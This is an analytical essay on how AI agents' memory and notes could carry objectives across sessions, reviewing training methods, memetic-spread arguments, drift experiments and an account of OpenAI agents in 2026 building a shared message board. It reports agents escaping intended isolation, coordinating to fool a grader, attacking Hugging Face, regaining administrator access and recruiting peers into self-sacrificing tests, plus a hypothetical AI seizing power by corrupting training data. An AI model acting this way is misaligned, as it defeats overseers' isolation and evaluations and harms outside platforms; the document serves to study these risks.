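The closest published match to the forty sessions comes from JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained one model on shopping, software repair, research questions and machine-learning tasks. Under their method, CAMG-RL, the model writes and reads ordinary files in a workspace that lasts for one episode, with no special memory tools.

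The shopping task has six purchases, each in its own session. A preference that the customer reveals in one session may determine the right choice in another, but the software clears the transcript after every correct purchase that leads to a further session. Before clearing it, the software prompts the model to write a file of up to 8,192 bytes for its next context. Writing the file takes one of the episode's 42 actions. The new context contains only the file's location, so reading the file takes another action. Here *c* reflects the actions that the model could otherwise have used towards a purchase.

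Each of the first five correct purchases earns 1/7 and the last earns 2/7. Training credits each response with all the reward that follows it in the episode, without discounting, minus a second network's prediction of that reward. A good note written after the first purchase can therefore earn credit for the remaining 6/7, although the model loses its context before any of that reward arrives.

With 4 billion weights, the trained model succeeded on 54.4% of test tasks on average, up from 17.4% before training. A rival method that trained the model to summarise its context reached 48.0%. Luo and colleagues also tested whether the notes mattered:

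- They repeated the training but removed the learning signal from every response that touched a memory file. Success fell to 21.1%. The change also removed some ordinary work, because a single response could edit both kinds of file.
- They blanked the trained model's memory files at the first change of context, which lowered success by 14.1 points. Substituting notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5.
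- They counted the episodes in which the model saved something beyond the requested file, retrieved it and used it. The share rose from 8.0% in the first quarter of training to 20.9% in the last.

The 21.1% figure most clearly indicates why developers reward notes for later results. Training the model on everything except its memory actions barely improved it.

### Commercial models trained across context resets

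Commercial developers have adopted the same idea for much larger models. In training for Composer 2, which has about a trillion weights, one attempt at a task can run through several contexts linked by summaries. Cursor applies the final reward to every token the model produced in that chain. The model becomes more likely to write the kinds of summaries that led to good results and less likely to write those that lost something important. As Cassano and Rush explain, this lets the developer train on tasks much longer than the context window. In one 170-turn task, a summary the model wrote listed what was still broken and what "the next assistant" should do. Cursor also penalises the model for adding items to a to-do list and leaving them unfinished, which encourages it to follow through on written plans.

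OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the coding model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". In internal evaluations, the model worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours. OpenAI didn't explain how it assigned reward across those windows, so it's unclear from the announcement whether it rewarded summaries based on the final result, as Cursor does.

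Giving the same reward to a whole chain is simple but imprecise, because a summary's effect depends on many later actions and perhaps on further summaries. *RECAP* (2026) notes this problem and proposes an additional signal that evaluates each summary directly. This signal would make the credit more accurate, but the final reward would still apply to what the model did before each reset.

### How far the incentive reaches

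Most of these methods extend the incentivized episode beyond a single context, and in each method the episode ends with whatever unit the designers chose to reward.

| Method | What earns the credit | Longest span rewarded | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-R2 (Yan and colleagues) | Answers from the final memory | 32 sessions of conversation | Model weights |
| MGPO (Tang and colleagues) | A rewrite's gain on current and later chunks | One document | Weights of the model that writes the memory |
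| CAMG-RL (Luo and colleagues) | All later reward in the episode | One task of 30 to 42 actions | Model weights |
| Composer 2 (Cursor) | The final reward for a coding task | One task, across several contexts | Model weights |
| MemQ (Liao and colleagues) | Success with a memory or its descendants | Many tasks, fading with each link | Values in the store |

In CAMG-RL, the software deletes the workspace when an episode ends, so a note could never help in the next episode. Luo and colleagues list the restriction to one episode and the use of models with at most 9 billion weights as limitations. The other academic experiments that trained a model's weights used models of similar size, and most of the tasks involve recalling facts or finishing a well-defined piece of code. None of them trains a model on a research project whose later questions depend on findings from earlier sessions.

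Even if the laboratory scored the forty-session project as a whole, training would not reward session 40 for leaving anything for the next project. That would require a store that survives the project and a reward that depends on the next project's results. The incentive alone doesn't establish whether a model trained this way would also come to *want* results beyond the period its reward covers.

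Time is a more immediate limit. A single GRPO comparison between 16 copies of the project would use 640 hours of running time. It would also take at least 40 hours to finish, however many computers the laboratory had, because each session needs the notebook from the one before.

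## What a cross-episode objective is and where one could come from

A *cross-episode objective* is an aim that leads a model to give up something in the present session for results in later ones. Suppose a model spends five minutes of session 15 writing a careful note about step sizes, and in session 16 the note saves it from repeating a failed experiment. The note doesn't prove that the model has such an aim. A model could write the same note purely out of habit, or as a small step in a plan that extends far beyond the project.

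### Four explanations for one note

A model with a *habit* of writing good notes writes them because it learned to do so in similar situations, much as a tidy programmer comments code without thinking about who will read it. A model with a *project objective* aims for a faster training algorithm by session 40 and writes notes because they help. A model with a *wish for later reward* aims for high scores in later sessions, whether or not the algorithm improves. A model with an *open-ended goal* pursues something with no end date, such as ever faster algorithms or more influence for itself.

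While the project runs normally, all four models might write identical notes. The laboratory could try to distinguish them by changing the circumstances, provided the model believes what the laboratory tells it:

| What the session learns | Habit | Project objective | Wish for later reward | Open-ended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 15: the laboratory will wipe the notebook tonight | Writes the note anyway | Spends the time on the algorithm | Spends the time on its own score | May look for somewhere else to leave the information |
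| Session 15: later sessions will run, but without scores | Writes the note | Writes the note | Has no reason to write | Writes if the note serves the goal |
| Session 20: a flaw in the speed test lets a useless algorithm score well | Records the flaw like any other finding | Reports the flaw, because the aim is a useful algorithm | Tells later sessions how to exploit it | Depends on whether a high score or a good algorithm serves the goal |
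| Session 40: another project will inherit the notebook | Writes the usual note | Spends the hour finishing the algorithm | Writes if the next project's scores matter to it | Writes if the next project can serve the goal |

Whether a model wants reward from later sessions depends on what it considers itself to be. Session 16 has the same weights as session 15 but none of its context. In session 15, the model would count session 16's score as its own if it identifies with the weights, or with every model that shares its name, but not if it identifies only with the current run. People usually refer to an AI system by a single name, as if it were one individual, which may encourage the broader view.

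These tests can mislead. A model could easily learn a habit with an exception, such as skipping the note if nobody will read it. A model with an open-ended goal might also recognise a test and behave as if its aims ended with the project. Unfamiliar situations are more informative because the model has had no chance to form a habit for them, but the laboratory is still inferring an aim from behaviour. Real models may also have a mixture of these motives.

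A project objective is a cross-episode objective if "episode" means a session. But if the laboratory scores only the finished project, the incentivized episode lasts until session 40, and an objective that ends there stays within the episode. The laboratory was hoping for such an objective, but it could still be harmful, since a model can also seek power before the episode ends. The kind of deceptive model that worries Carlsmith most would need an objective that extends beyond the episode.

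### From a credited note to a learned aim

An aim could enter the weights through training. The argument that rewarding notes for later success would produce an open-ended goal has five premises:

1. Training credits session 15's note for results in later sessions.
2. The credit is accurate enough for the model to learn from it.
3. The model learns to aim at those later results, and doesn't just acquire habits that happen to produce them.
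4. The aim extends past session 40, where the reward stops.
5. Further training doesn't remove the aim.

The first three are enough for a project objective. The methods in the previous section support the first two, though so far only for tasks much simpler than a long research project.

One objection to the third premise is that a habit may earn as much reward as an aim. Suppose writing a note lowers the present session's score by 3 points. In thirty of the project's forty sessions, the note would raise later scores by a total of 5 points, and in the other ten it would have no effect on them. A model that always writes a note gains 30 × 5 − 40 × 3 = 30 points over the project. A model that correctly predicts which notes will help gains 30 × 2 = 60, so training favours the second model. But a simple rule might do nearly as well. If "write a note after every failed experiment" produced 27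 of the useful notes and one useless one, it would gain 27 × 2 − 3 = 51 points.

Aiming at later results has the biggest advantage where no simple rule covers most cases. Shopping tasks with six purchases are much alike, so a simple rule could cover most of them. Research projects differ more from one another, and what the next session needs to know often depends on a finding that nobody expected. The third premise is therefore more plausible for research than for the tasks developers have used in published experiments. Even in research, a model might predict which notes will be useful without having any goal, much as a chess program evaluates positions it will never reach.

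The main reply to the fourth premise is that credit stops when the project ends. An open-ended goal that makes no difference before session 40 earns the same 60 points as a project objective, so the reward doesn't favour it. If the goal takes time away from the project, training discourages it, as it did reserving computing time for next week's runs. Carlsmith observes that this reply is equally strong for month-long and five-minute episodes.

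Carlsmith nevertheless suspects that longer episodes make goals beyond the episode at least somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that such a goal may need more than a single change inside the model, including habits of attention, beliefs and rules of thumb that are useful for thinking about the future. A model trained on month-long episodes would have more practice reasoning about distant consequences and be better at predicting them, so it would have less left to develop. He also has a "hazy intuition" that a model trained to care about a month is more likely to adopt the indefinite future as its horizon than one trained to care about five minutes. He can't justify this, and he doubts that "five minutes" is a meaningfully simpler idea than "a month".

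So a goal may generalise further than training rewarded it, which may depend on whether the model ever learned in training where to stop. If the laboratory deletes the whole workspace after each training project, nothing that session 40 leaves behind can affect anything. The model then gets no reward for planning past the end of a project, but it also has few occasions to do so and is rarely penalised for it. It could finish training with an aim that has no end date, such as "make training algorithms faster", because an end date never affected its reward. If training projects overlapped, a model that helped a neighbouring project at the expense of its own would lose reward, so training could correct this behaviour.

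The fifth premise is the hardest to assess. An open-ended goal could survive training for either of the reasons that applied to short episodes. Training may be too slack to remove the goal, or the model may score well in order to protect it. The first explanation requires fewer assumptions, because the model doesn't need to already have a settled goal and understand how training works.

### Asking for distant results within a short episode

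Training a model on distant results can take too long. If a developer rewarded a model for raising a company's profit over the next year, each attempt would take a year, leaving time for only a handful. Carlsmith expects this problem to push developers towards other methods, such as building an agent out of trained models whose training never depended directly on the long-term goal. The forty-session project with fixed weights uses such an agent, and its long-term goal comes from the half page of instructions.

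Another method keeps the episodes short but rewards the model for behaviour that someone judges will lead to the right long-term results. The hourly grader who rewarded helpful-looking notes worked this way. The incentivized episode is only an hour, but the developer is trying to make the model care about results beyond it. Carlsmith describes this as deliberately creating a form of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model learns a goal other than the one its reward strictly specifies.

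It might not work, because the model could learn to please the grader, an aim confined to the hour. If it does work, Carlsmith sees two risks that are greater than with long episodes. First, how far ahead the model learns to look depends on how far ahead the grader looks and is no longer limited by the length of the episode. Second, a forecast of distant results is less precise than the results themselves. A grader may correctly predict that a plan will make a company successful in three years but miss that it will also do a lot of harm to others. A reward given after three years could take the harm into account, but this grader would reinforce an aim that ignores the harm as strongly as one that avoids it.

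On the other side, Carlsmith argues that if a supervisor is hard to manipulate and good at judging what will raise long-term profit, an employee can get the best reviews by simply pursuing long-term profit, without thinking about the supervisor. A model in the same position would gain little by gaming its training. Still, for a laboratory choosing between an hourly grader and a score after session 40, the shorter incentivized episode may not be the safer one.

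Training may also continue after a model's release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in a 2026 series on continual learning (learning that persists while a system is in use), considers models whose weights change as they work. It argues that developers would lose much of their control over what such a model generalises from. Before release, they can remove training tasks that encourage bad behaviour. Afterwards, the model learns to do well at whatever job it has, and some jobs have poor incentives. People paid by the billable hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. The post also suggests that jobs lasting weeks may add pressure to reason about distant consequences. It expresses cautious optimism that developers could counteract these effects by regularly giving the model further character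 training.

### An aim in the notebook

An aim can also carry over to later sessions without any change to the weights. In the earlier formula π(*h*ₖ | *x*ₖ, *m*ₖ), training changes π and a note changes the store *m*ₖ, but the note can change behaviour just as much. If the model writes "the real purpose of this project is to show that small networks can replace large ones" in session 12, it may choose its experiments in session 13 to serve that purpose, even if training never gave it that purpose.

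A cross-episode objective can arise without anyone writing it down as an objective. Herd's note about AI agents being people would create one through the values that later sessions already have. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd also suggests that an agent that reflects on its beliefs and values and stores its conclusions might gradually make them more coherent, which he calls *value crystallization*. This could produce a stable set of values, for better or worse, but he finds it hard to predict which set because the outcome may depend on the order in which the agent reaches its conclusions.

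The continual-learning series develops a similar idea called *value systematization*, which it takes from the researcher Richard Ngo. An agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. The standard example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions, notices that many of them concern welfare, and becomes a utilitarian who cares mainly about maximising it. Some results of this process are widely admired, such as concern for animals, but others would appal almost everyone, such as a version of utilitarianism that endorses killing to end suffering.

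*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that thinking about how to reach a goal is hard to separate from asking whether the goal is worth reaching, because the first sometimes involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing. It adds that a model might question its higher-level goals when two of its goals conflict, or when it meets a situation for which people have no clear preferences. Developers may also ask for such reflection. In its constitution for Claude, for example, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them. The post acknowledges that several other researchers don't share its view of what triggers systematization.

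A store can preserve the conclusions of such reflection, and if many sessions share the store, one session's conclusion becomes part of the starting point for all the others. In the forty-session project, session 22 might decide that "faster" should include the energy used by the computers and record this as a settled definition. The new definition may be an improvement, but it changes the project's aim, and the laboratory will find out only if somebody reads the notebook.

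### Which memories would spread

Some aims written into a store may be more likely to last than others. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), Alex Mallen argues that values involving long-term influence are especially likely to be passed on. If one session out of many acquires such a value, that session has a reason to make later sessions share it, for instance by writing a persuasive note, whereas a session that merely likes short variable names has no such reason. Mallen thinks that many of these influence-seeking values are dangerous. He uses *memetic spread* to mean the process by which an initially rare disposition becomes more common or stronger through long-term memory.

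In Mallen's example, an AI system sometimes notices that it dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does nothing that outlasts the session, but occasionally it writes a prominent note, in a form that people can't read, to make later sessions more concerned about the treatment of AI. Over many sessions, this concern could grow into a lasting value strong enough to motivate an attempt to take power from the developer, perhaps by corrupting the data for future models. Mallen remarks that the system's motives might be justifiable.

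He uses "long-term memory" to mean a store that persists across many tasks, perhaps for as long as the model is in use. He contrasts it with the working memory that a small group of sessions shares during one task. The notebook in the forty-session project is close to working memory if the laboratory deletes it after session 40, but it becomes long-term memory if the laboratory keeps it for the next project. The decision to keep old notebooks therefore matters more for this argument than the number of sessions in a project.

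A commenter on Mallen's post replies that memories that spread quickly would outcompete ones that serve a distant aim. Suppose a tip that saves time today spreads to 20% more files each session, while a note that serves a distant aim spreads to only 5% more. After thirty sessions, the tip would be in about 237 times as many files as at the start and the note in about 4 times as many. Selection for long-term success is also slow. If developers kept or deleted memories according to how much they helped six-month projects, they would complete only two rounds of selection a year, compared with 365 if they judged memories daily. On this view, the harmful memories to expect soon are ones that encourage sloppy work or cheating on tests, like the papers with invented results that circulated among Schmidgall and Moor's agents.

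The strength of this point depends on how the store works. Tam and colleagues tested a library of lessons that removed any lesson the agent hadn't used for five attempts, and a patient note would soon disappear under that rule. But many systems load the same memory file into every session. In those systems, a patient note only has to avoid deletion. It doesn't have to become more common than the useful tips, because the agent reads both in every session.

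According to the same reply, if training didn't produce a power-seeking model, notes are unlikely to do so, because selection among written notes is probably weaker than reinforcement learning and every session runs on the weights of a model whose developers tried to make it well behaved. One answer in the same discussion is that work done in training usually doesn't last, whereas work done in use continues to matter. A session that expects its successors to carry on the same project has an obvious reason to care what they will value. A dangerous aim might also come from an unusually ambitious task rather than from competition among notes, and with many copies of a model in use, it would need to arise only once.

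Neither side had much evidence. In 2025, Mallen called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. More recent experiments test parts of the argument, beginning with whether stored text affects behaviour where it shouldn't.

### How stored text changes answers and actions

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as chat assistants with stored facts about a user. Each test had a question and 4 to 16 memories, which were placed in the model's instructions. In 200 tests, some of the memories came from a different area of life than the question, and the model failed if it let irrelevant ones distort its answer. In another 200, the question called for an objective answer, and the model failed if it deferred to beliefs or traits recorded in memory. Another 100 tests checked that models could use relevant memories.

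The median model failed 53% of the tests on irrelevant memories, almost 98% of those on deference to stored beliefs, and 16.5% of those where memory was supposed to help. Failure rates on the irrelevant-memory tests ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. Even GPT-5.2 deferred to the stored beliefs in 59% of tests.

These rates overstate how often an ordinary answer would go wrong. Pulipaka and colleagues sampled three answers to each question and counted a failure if any of them was bad. A model that fails 53% of tests by this rule gives a bad answer between 22% and 53% of the time, depending on how much its mistakes cluster on the same questions. The researchers also used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, though people then checked every test for realism. But the memories clearly made a difference. When the researchers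 swapped them at random between tests, failures from irrelevant memories fell by a factor of 2 to 12, and turning memory off substantially reduced deference.

The stored facts described users, not aims, and the models had nothing to gain or lose in a later conversation. The benchmark therefore provides strong evidence that a memory can influence a session where it is irrelevant, but it provides no evidence about cross-episode objectives. It also excluded agents that use tools, in which Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They stored signs of a user's personality, such as impatience or concern about cost, and then gave agents professional tasks where these traits were irrelevant. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, the agents chose worse tool settings at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories.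 These scenarios, too, were refined to expose the problem. The finding suggests that, in the forty sessions, a remark in the notebook about the laboratory's tight budget could affect experiments where money is no concern.

Repeated rewriting can make such a remark stronger. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how a mild preference can intensify each time an agent summarises its memory, until the agent acts against what the user wanted. "Prefers cheaper runs" might turn into "avoid expensive runs" and then into "never exceed the budget". The notebook would then contain what looks like a new aim, although the agent had not tried to create one in any session.

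### Agents that get worse as their memory grows

Researchers supplied the memories in those studies. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that build memory from their own work. In one experiment, a coding agent went through three rounds of ordinary software problems and distilled strategies from its attempts. With those strategies in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

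The strategies were about solving coding problems, and nothing in that procedure taught the agent to want harmful code. With a context full of these strategies, the agent may have treated a request for code as another problem to solve. The experiment compared having the strategies with having no memory, so it can't separate the effect of their content from the effect of any long text about getting code to work.

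The behavior in a second experiment comes closer to pursuing an aim. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and tested seven models on them. Each case contained a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had received good feedback, even though it now harmed the user or the business. For example, a medical agent that had been praised for being reassuring advised a gunshot victim to take deep breaths. No model did this kind of thing without the histories.

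Shao and colleagues also let a customer-service agent build up its own history over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, then abruptly got worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. One entry was enough to cause this change, so a notebook can start causing trouble even after fifty sessions without any.

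This agent may have been copying a past success rather than seeking reward, since either would produce the same behaviour. It could get its high rating in the same conversation, so it gave up nothing for later ones. Another result suggests imitation. When the instructions said that memories were for reference only and that the agent had to decide for itself, the average rate of harmful choices in the hand-written cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. A single instruction would probably have had less effect on a firmly held aim.

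### Inheriting another agent's aim

The half page of instructions is supposed to keep all forty sessions on one objective. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions can keep a session on its objective when it takes over an earlier agent's record.

Their agents managed a simulated fund. The instructions told them to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged them to invest in companies with low emissions, and they couldn't do both. The researchers measured drift from 0, when all the money was in stocks that served the instructed goal, to 1, when all of it was in stocks that served the other one:

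drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total budget

A fund with three-quarters of its money in line with the goal therefore has a drift of 0.25. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, drifted towards low emissions. The newer models, all from 2025, showed almost no drift.

The researchers then gave the newer models the full record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, mostly followed the earlier agent and increased the drift. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. In a harder version, where the goal changed partway through the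 earlier record, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully every time. Several other models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old holdings, so the portfolio, itself a form of stored state, still partly reflected the earlier agent's aim.

Another test resembles the laboratory rewriting its half page. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers changed the goal in its instructions to low emissions and left the record in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did.

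This is better evidence about objectives than a leaked preference, because the record changed what the agents were working towards. But the successors received a complete transcript, which offers many more actions to imitate than a short note does. A model that continues a pattern in a transcript may be following the record without having adopted its aim. To show that it had, researchers would have to see it pursue the aim by new means, or give something up for it after the record was gone. Menon and colleagues also ran a version set in a hospital emergency room and concluded that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

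Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the store route so far in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. They used instructions to give one session a misaligned goal, and a later session with ordinary instructions acted on that goal in 58% of runs. The rate was 18% when the first session's instructions described only values, and zero in the control runs. This confirms that a store can carry an aim from a session that has it to one that doesn't. The experiment can't measure how often a model would acquire such an aim without being given one, which is the part of Mallen's argument that remains speculative.

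### Personas that users carried between chats

Outside the laboratory, the closest thing to memetic spread has relied on people to store the text and pass it on. In 2025, Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had awakened a conscious being in a chatbot. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* reports that these personas used similar mystical language, which often referred to spirals, and that users helped to spread them. Some users posted *seeds*, short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chats. Others saved *spores*, longer files that defined a particular persona so that it could continue in a new chat or on another company's model. When Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, about half produced the expected kind of persona.

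CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a summary of these cases, reports that about 30% went on to a "project", such as spreading seeds or campaigning for AI rights. Some personas and their users also published long manifestos, often explicitly to get their ideas into future models' training data. If that worked, an aim that had spread as text would end up in those models' weights.

ChatGPT's memory may have contributed. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to a user's past chats, and some users credited this with sustaining their persona. But the sharp increase in cases began around the start of April. Lopez thinks a model update on 27 March is more likely to be the main cause, though she allows that OpenAI might have been testing the memory feature in the weeks before its release.

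These cases show that text can recreate a recognisable character in a fresh session, even on a model with different weights. They are weaker evidence that the character wanted to spread. Lopez compares the personas to biological parasites, which can benefit from a host without intending to. A simpler explanation, suggested in a comment under *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, is that users who believed the personas were conscious beings in a precarious position may have been trying to help them. In that case, the aim that lasted from one chat to the next was the user's. Lopez could also see only the personas that somebody had chosen to post, so her survey doesn't measure how many disappeared when a chat ended, or how many asked to be carried further and were refused.

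## The shared message board in OpenAI's 2026 training and evaluation runs

At OpenAI in 2026, agents made a shared store for themselves, whereas in most of the cases so far, people set up the store or carried text from one chat to the next. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they could all reach an internal service for installing software, and some began to leave messages there. The first messages appeared in training runs in May, and a much busier board followed in July, during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files to the July board in less than a week. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

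Unlike the forty sessions, most of these agents ran in parallel, and some ran for days. But each was a separate run with its own task, and the board let them work on something none of them could have finished alone.

### From a missing file to a message board

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't get. It left a note in the shared service asking any agent with the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but its significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who later handled the security response. In early July, the agents' heavy use brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July, which wiped the messages as a side effect.

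Testing resumed the next day with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. By 8 July, some were exchanging messages again, and that night another agent, unaware of their board, started the board that most would use. Within three hours of the first message there, 53 agents had posted on it. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

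Most agents that came to the board couldn't solve their tasks and wanted the automatic grader to pass them anyway. Within hours, they had a way to work out the hidden strings without using the flaws. But after reading the benchmark's paper, they believed the grader would also check how they had found the answer. They spent days looking for a way to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so this work gained them nothing.

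The board was mainly shared state, but it also served as persistent memory. When an agent's computer reset, the agent's memory returned to an earlier point, but its messages stayed on the board. Some agents began to back up their notes there. One agent found messages it couldn't remember writing.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they studied dates from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they say none of the removed material was important to their conclusions, except where noted. Their work did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

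Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and they estimate that these cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Many transcripts run to millions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. It made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them, and they warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated and their reasoning more innocent than they were. This matters particularly for the stories of sacrifice, because GPT-5.6 Sol selected many of them.

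The investigators also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They could read what agents wrote about their reasons, but they couldn't change an agent's circumstances to see whether it acted differently.

### What survived the wipe

On 6 July, OpenAI unintentionally erased everything on the agents' shared message board, but within two days the agents were using a board again.

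OpenAI's technical report notes that the research model had been in training while the old board existed. The practice may therefore have survived in the model's weights. But the agent that started the main board also worked out the idea step by step in its reasoning. It noticed that other agents were using the same service, concluded that its task was impossible, and realised that it could ask them for help. A capable model might have thought of this without earlier experience. Two agents also invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other, apparently independently, so sessions with the same weights and the same problem can find the same solution without shared storage to pass it on.

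Both explanations could be true, since training could make an idea easier to rediscover. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to repeat the test with a version of the model that had never trained with a message board. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators report such a comparison.

The store also linked agents with different weights. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. Data passed from the earlier agents to the later ones, but this is little evidence about whether they shared plans or aims.

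### Notes for an agent with a larger budget

About ten hours after the main board opened, a new agent introduced itself to the agent that had started the board. The new agent had exactly the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and it asked for the first agent's full notes. The first agent reasoned that the new one could "take over research" and posted an encoded file of its findings and unfinished projects.

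This handover is the clearest example of continuity of data in the incident. The successor learned from the file that the founder had already inspected one piece of source code, and decided not to inspect it again. The founder also told it that agents could already work out the hidden string but that the grader was strict about how they obtained it. The claim about the grader was false, and it made much of the later work pointless. Neither agent could easily discover the mistake, because the grader ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped working.

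The successor also continued the plans in the file, dividing lines of work among other agents and sending hundreds of assignments rather than just carrying out a list of steps. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

It is harder to attribute the agents' shared objective to the notes, because both agents had the same task from the start. Their instructions could have given them a common aim, as the half page does for the forty sessions. But those instructions told them to use a particular flaw, and by the time of the handover the founder was trying to get a pass without using it. The successor tried to do the same by several routes at once. It later sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face and the test's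 systems. When they found none, it seemed to stop pursuing the attack, as an agent would if it prioritized the result over the plan. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

The effective horizon of the work was longer than the founder's budget alone would have allowed, but how much longer is less clear because the two agents overlapped. After the handover, the founder was still testing other agents' discoveries later that day.

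The founder didn't need a cross-episode objective to share its notes. Writing them took little effort, and the successor might have found a cheat in time for the founder to use it.

### Experiments that could cost an agent its task

Other agents took larger risks, endangering their own tasks to produce information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues call these tests *self-risking experiments*. In some, an agent tried to shut down the program it was supposed to be working on, to see what would replace it. If nothing did, the agent would almost certainly fail. In others, an agent arranged for information about the grader to reach the board after it had submitted its answer, when the agent would no longer be running to read the information.

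One early volunteer, with only a small budget left, announced its test and never reported back. The volunteer gained nothing from the test, but other agents learned from it. Within ten minutes, they posted warnings against trying the same thing, and they became more cautious about similar tests.

A cross-episode objective involves a sacrifice for later sessions. This case doesn't fit that wording exactly, because many of the sessions that could benefit were running at the same time as the volunteer. But the order matters less than the boundary between runs, since a volunteer's own score couldn't reflect what other agents did with its information, whenever they used it. If the definition covers results in any other session, these experiments may qualify.

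They meet it only if the volunteer gave something up. Many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the hidden string before they could earn it. Suppose such an agent puts its chance of passing at 2% and expects its test to raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. It risks an expected 0.02 passes of its own to produce an expected three for the others, so it would volunteer even if it valued another agent's pass at a hundredth of its own. If its own chance were 80%, it would have to value another agent's pass at more than a quarter of its own. Volunteering by agents with a good chance of passing would therefore be much stronger evidence.

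The best-documented agent of that kind had proposed the experiments on the grader, and several others tried them before its turn came. Shortly before submitting its answer, it estimated that its test had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its submission, so it deleted the test.

Another agent still had a very large budget when others asked it to end its run early for an experiment. It objected that this would forfeit its own chance. After they urged it to go ahead, it agreed, reasoning that its "own utility" might already be close to zero. Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine how that experiment went.

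This agent and others like it were wrong about their prospects. OpenAI's grader didn't check how they got the string, so they could have passed by submitting it, and those that ended their runs gave up a good deal more than they thought. But any objective attributed to an agent has to explain the choice it believed it was making, and most of these agents believed they had little to lose. The board had helped spread that mistaken belief.

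### Why an agent might volunteer

The difficulty of the tasks explains much of the activity on the board. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part. An agent that never gives up on an impossible task will eventually run out of permitted things to try, even if its only aim is its own score.

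A general cheat would also have helped the agents that worked on it, which explains most of the shared research and much of the attack on Hugging Face. The analysis model labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, but only 21 as wanting to help peers or the group. An agent could have several labels, and the investigators didn't check the labels carefully. Self-interest explains less well why agents volunteered for tests whose results arrived after they had stopped running. One agent noted in its reasoning that it wouldn't see the information and that sending it would be altruistic.

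Some volunteers were also under pressure. The successor assigned some agents to recruit others that had little budget left. One recruit promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told the recruit that it was already disqualified, that the information would help hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. The recruit wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided to keep its promise. The investigators couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment. Its behaviour might reflect concern for the group, or a habit of keeping promises or doing what it was told.

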